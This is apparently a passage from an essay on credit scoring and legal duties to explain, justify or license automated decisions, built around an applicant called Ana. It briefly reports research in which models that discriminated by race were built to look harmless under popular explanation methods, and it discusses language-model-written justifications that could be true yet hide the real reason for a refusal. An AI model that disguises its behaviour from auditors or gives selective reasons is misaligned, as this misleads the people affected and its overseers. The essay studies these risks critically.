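Ana might learn exactly how her score works and still think it unfair. Selbst and Barocas separate two problems that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow how it works, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but can't see why its rules make sense. They cite a study which found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer. An employer could explain a hiring rule based on this in one sentence, and a rejected applicant would still wonder what browsers have to do with the job.

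People usually judge such rules by intuition, which is good at catching obvious errors. For example, one model for pneumonia patients treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma patients had survived more often because they reached hospital sooner and got more intensive treatment. But intuition can also make a wrong explanation convincing. A program that distinguished wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the photo. Either animal could plausibly have been the one in the snow, and Selbst and Barocas admit that they disagreed about which it was until they checked.

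They therefore want companies to document how they built and used a model, including what they tried to predict, which alternatives they rejected and how much discretion their staff have. In Ana's case, the scoring firm would have to say whether it had tried to predict defaults or lenders' profits, and the bank would have to say why it chose 575. Like a duty to explain, a duty to justify would have to be divided between the two companies.

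### Justification before use

In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), Malgieri and Pasquale propose that the law presume high-risk models unlawful until their developers justify them, starting with the largest firms. They proposed doing this through licences in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). A developer would have to show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before selling it. They suggest the duty could begin with systems that affect more than a million people, and want at least a summary of the justification made public.

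Malgieri and Pasquale argue that regulators who act late may have no good options left. When Italy's data protection authority took action against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users who had come to depend on it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act but that an earlier check would have avoided the dilemma.

A licence would save Ana some work, because a regulator would have examined the score before she applied, but it would not reveal her outdated card balance. The scoring firm would also have trouble proving everything the licence required. Malgieri and Pasquale base their criteria on the GDPR's principles, which require a controller to show, for example, that it uses only the data it needs for its purpose. The scoring firm can't show this for a bank whose purpose and extra rules it doesn't know. Either the licence would have to limit how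 the firm's customers use the score, or the bank would need a licence as well.

### Reasons written to persuade

Górski applies the idea of justification to credit scoring and argues that the bank should supply it. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. Judges are expected to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to describe the brain activity behind their rulings. Górski compares a bank that buys a score to a judge who consults an expert. A Polish court isn't bound by the expert's opinion and can't justify its ruling merely by saying that the expert decided, so a bank shouldn't be able to justify its decision merely by pointing to the scoring firm.

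He describes justification as persuasive and suggests that language models could write it, with a layer of logical rules to guard against their errors. This is risky. Suppose the bank tells Ana that people with recent late payments default more often. That may be true and easy to defend, but a clean payment record alone would not have got her the loan. The bank would have justified that reason without mentioning the error that led it to reject her.

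The comparison with judges is also limited, because a judge's stated reasons can affect what happens later. A higher court can overturn a ruling if those reasons don't support it, and lawyers will quote them to the judge in later cases. The bank's letter to Ana has no effect on how the scoring software treats later applicants, because the software follows its actual rules whatever the letter said.

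A company cannot show that its decision was justified without finding out what the decision depended on. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, observes that if nobody can interpret a model, people can't discuss whether the factors behind its results are acceptable. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats explanation as a way for people to assess whether a decision is justified, and Malgieri and Pasquale say that explanation and justification belong together. Hildebrandt, in *Primitives of Legal Protection in the Era of Data-Driven Platforms*, asks for a right not to face automated decisions without a "contestable justification". Ana could hardly contest the bank's letter about late payments, because nothing in it is false.

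Technical explanations can mislead in the same way. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but appeared harmless when examined with two popular explanation methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an explanation offered as evidence of fairness may show only that someone generated an explanation.

### How penalties change the choice of model

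A duty to explain can also affect which model a company uses. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) models a firm choosing between an opaque system and one that people can understand. It deals with marketing, but lenders face much the same choice. Leaving aside one further term, the firm gives up the opaque system if

$$R_{\text{opaque}}-R_{\text{simple}}>\Pi_{\text{opaque}}-\Pi_{\text{simple}}$$

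where *Π* is the firm's profit and *R* is the penalty it expects from regulators.

Suppose an opaque model earns a lender an extra $2 million a year, and the fine for giving false reasons is $10 million. If regulators catch the lender one year in 20, the expected penalty is $500,000 a year, so the lender keeps the model. For the lender to drop it, regulators would have to catch the lender more than one year in five or raise the fine above $40 million.

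Researchers disagree about how much profit a lender would give up. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) warns that a duty to disclose the whole model often pushes companies towards simpler ones that predict less well, and that competitors could copy, say, a car insurer's pricing model without paying to develop it. It recommends partial disclosure, through explanations designed so that people who act on them don't end up worse off. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) acknowledge that readable models are sometimes less accurate, but they would rather accept that loss openly than rely on after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold". Cynthia Rudin expects the loss to be small and would require anyone who claims otherwise to prove it.

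Honest explanations may also give away trade secrets. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) argues that lenders would not use a model that others could easily reconstruct from its explanations. It proposes a method that always gives true reasons but conceals the exact line between approval and refusal, and reports that the method protected models against three kinds of attack. Concealing the line would put Ana at a disadvantage, because she needs it to know how far she fell short.

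In the marketing model, one firm earns the profit and pays the penalty, but in Ana's case these fall to different companies. If only the bank owes her an explanation, the bank pays the fine, while the scoring firm decides whether to rebuild its software and would pay for it. Neither has reason to weigh the fine against the cost of rebuilding. The scoring firm will weigh them only if it owes part of the explanation itself, or if its customers can pass their fines on to it, which a large bank might manage by contract.
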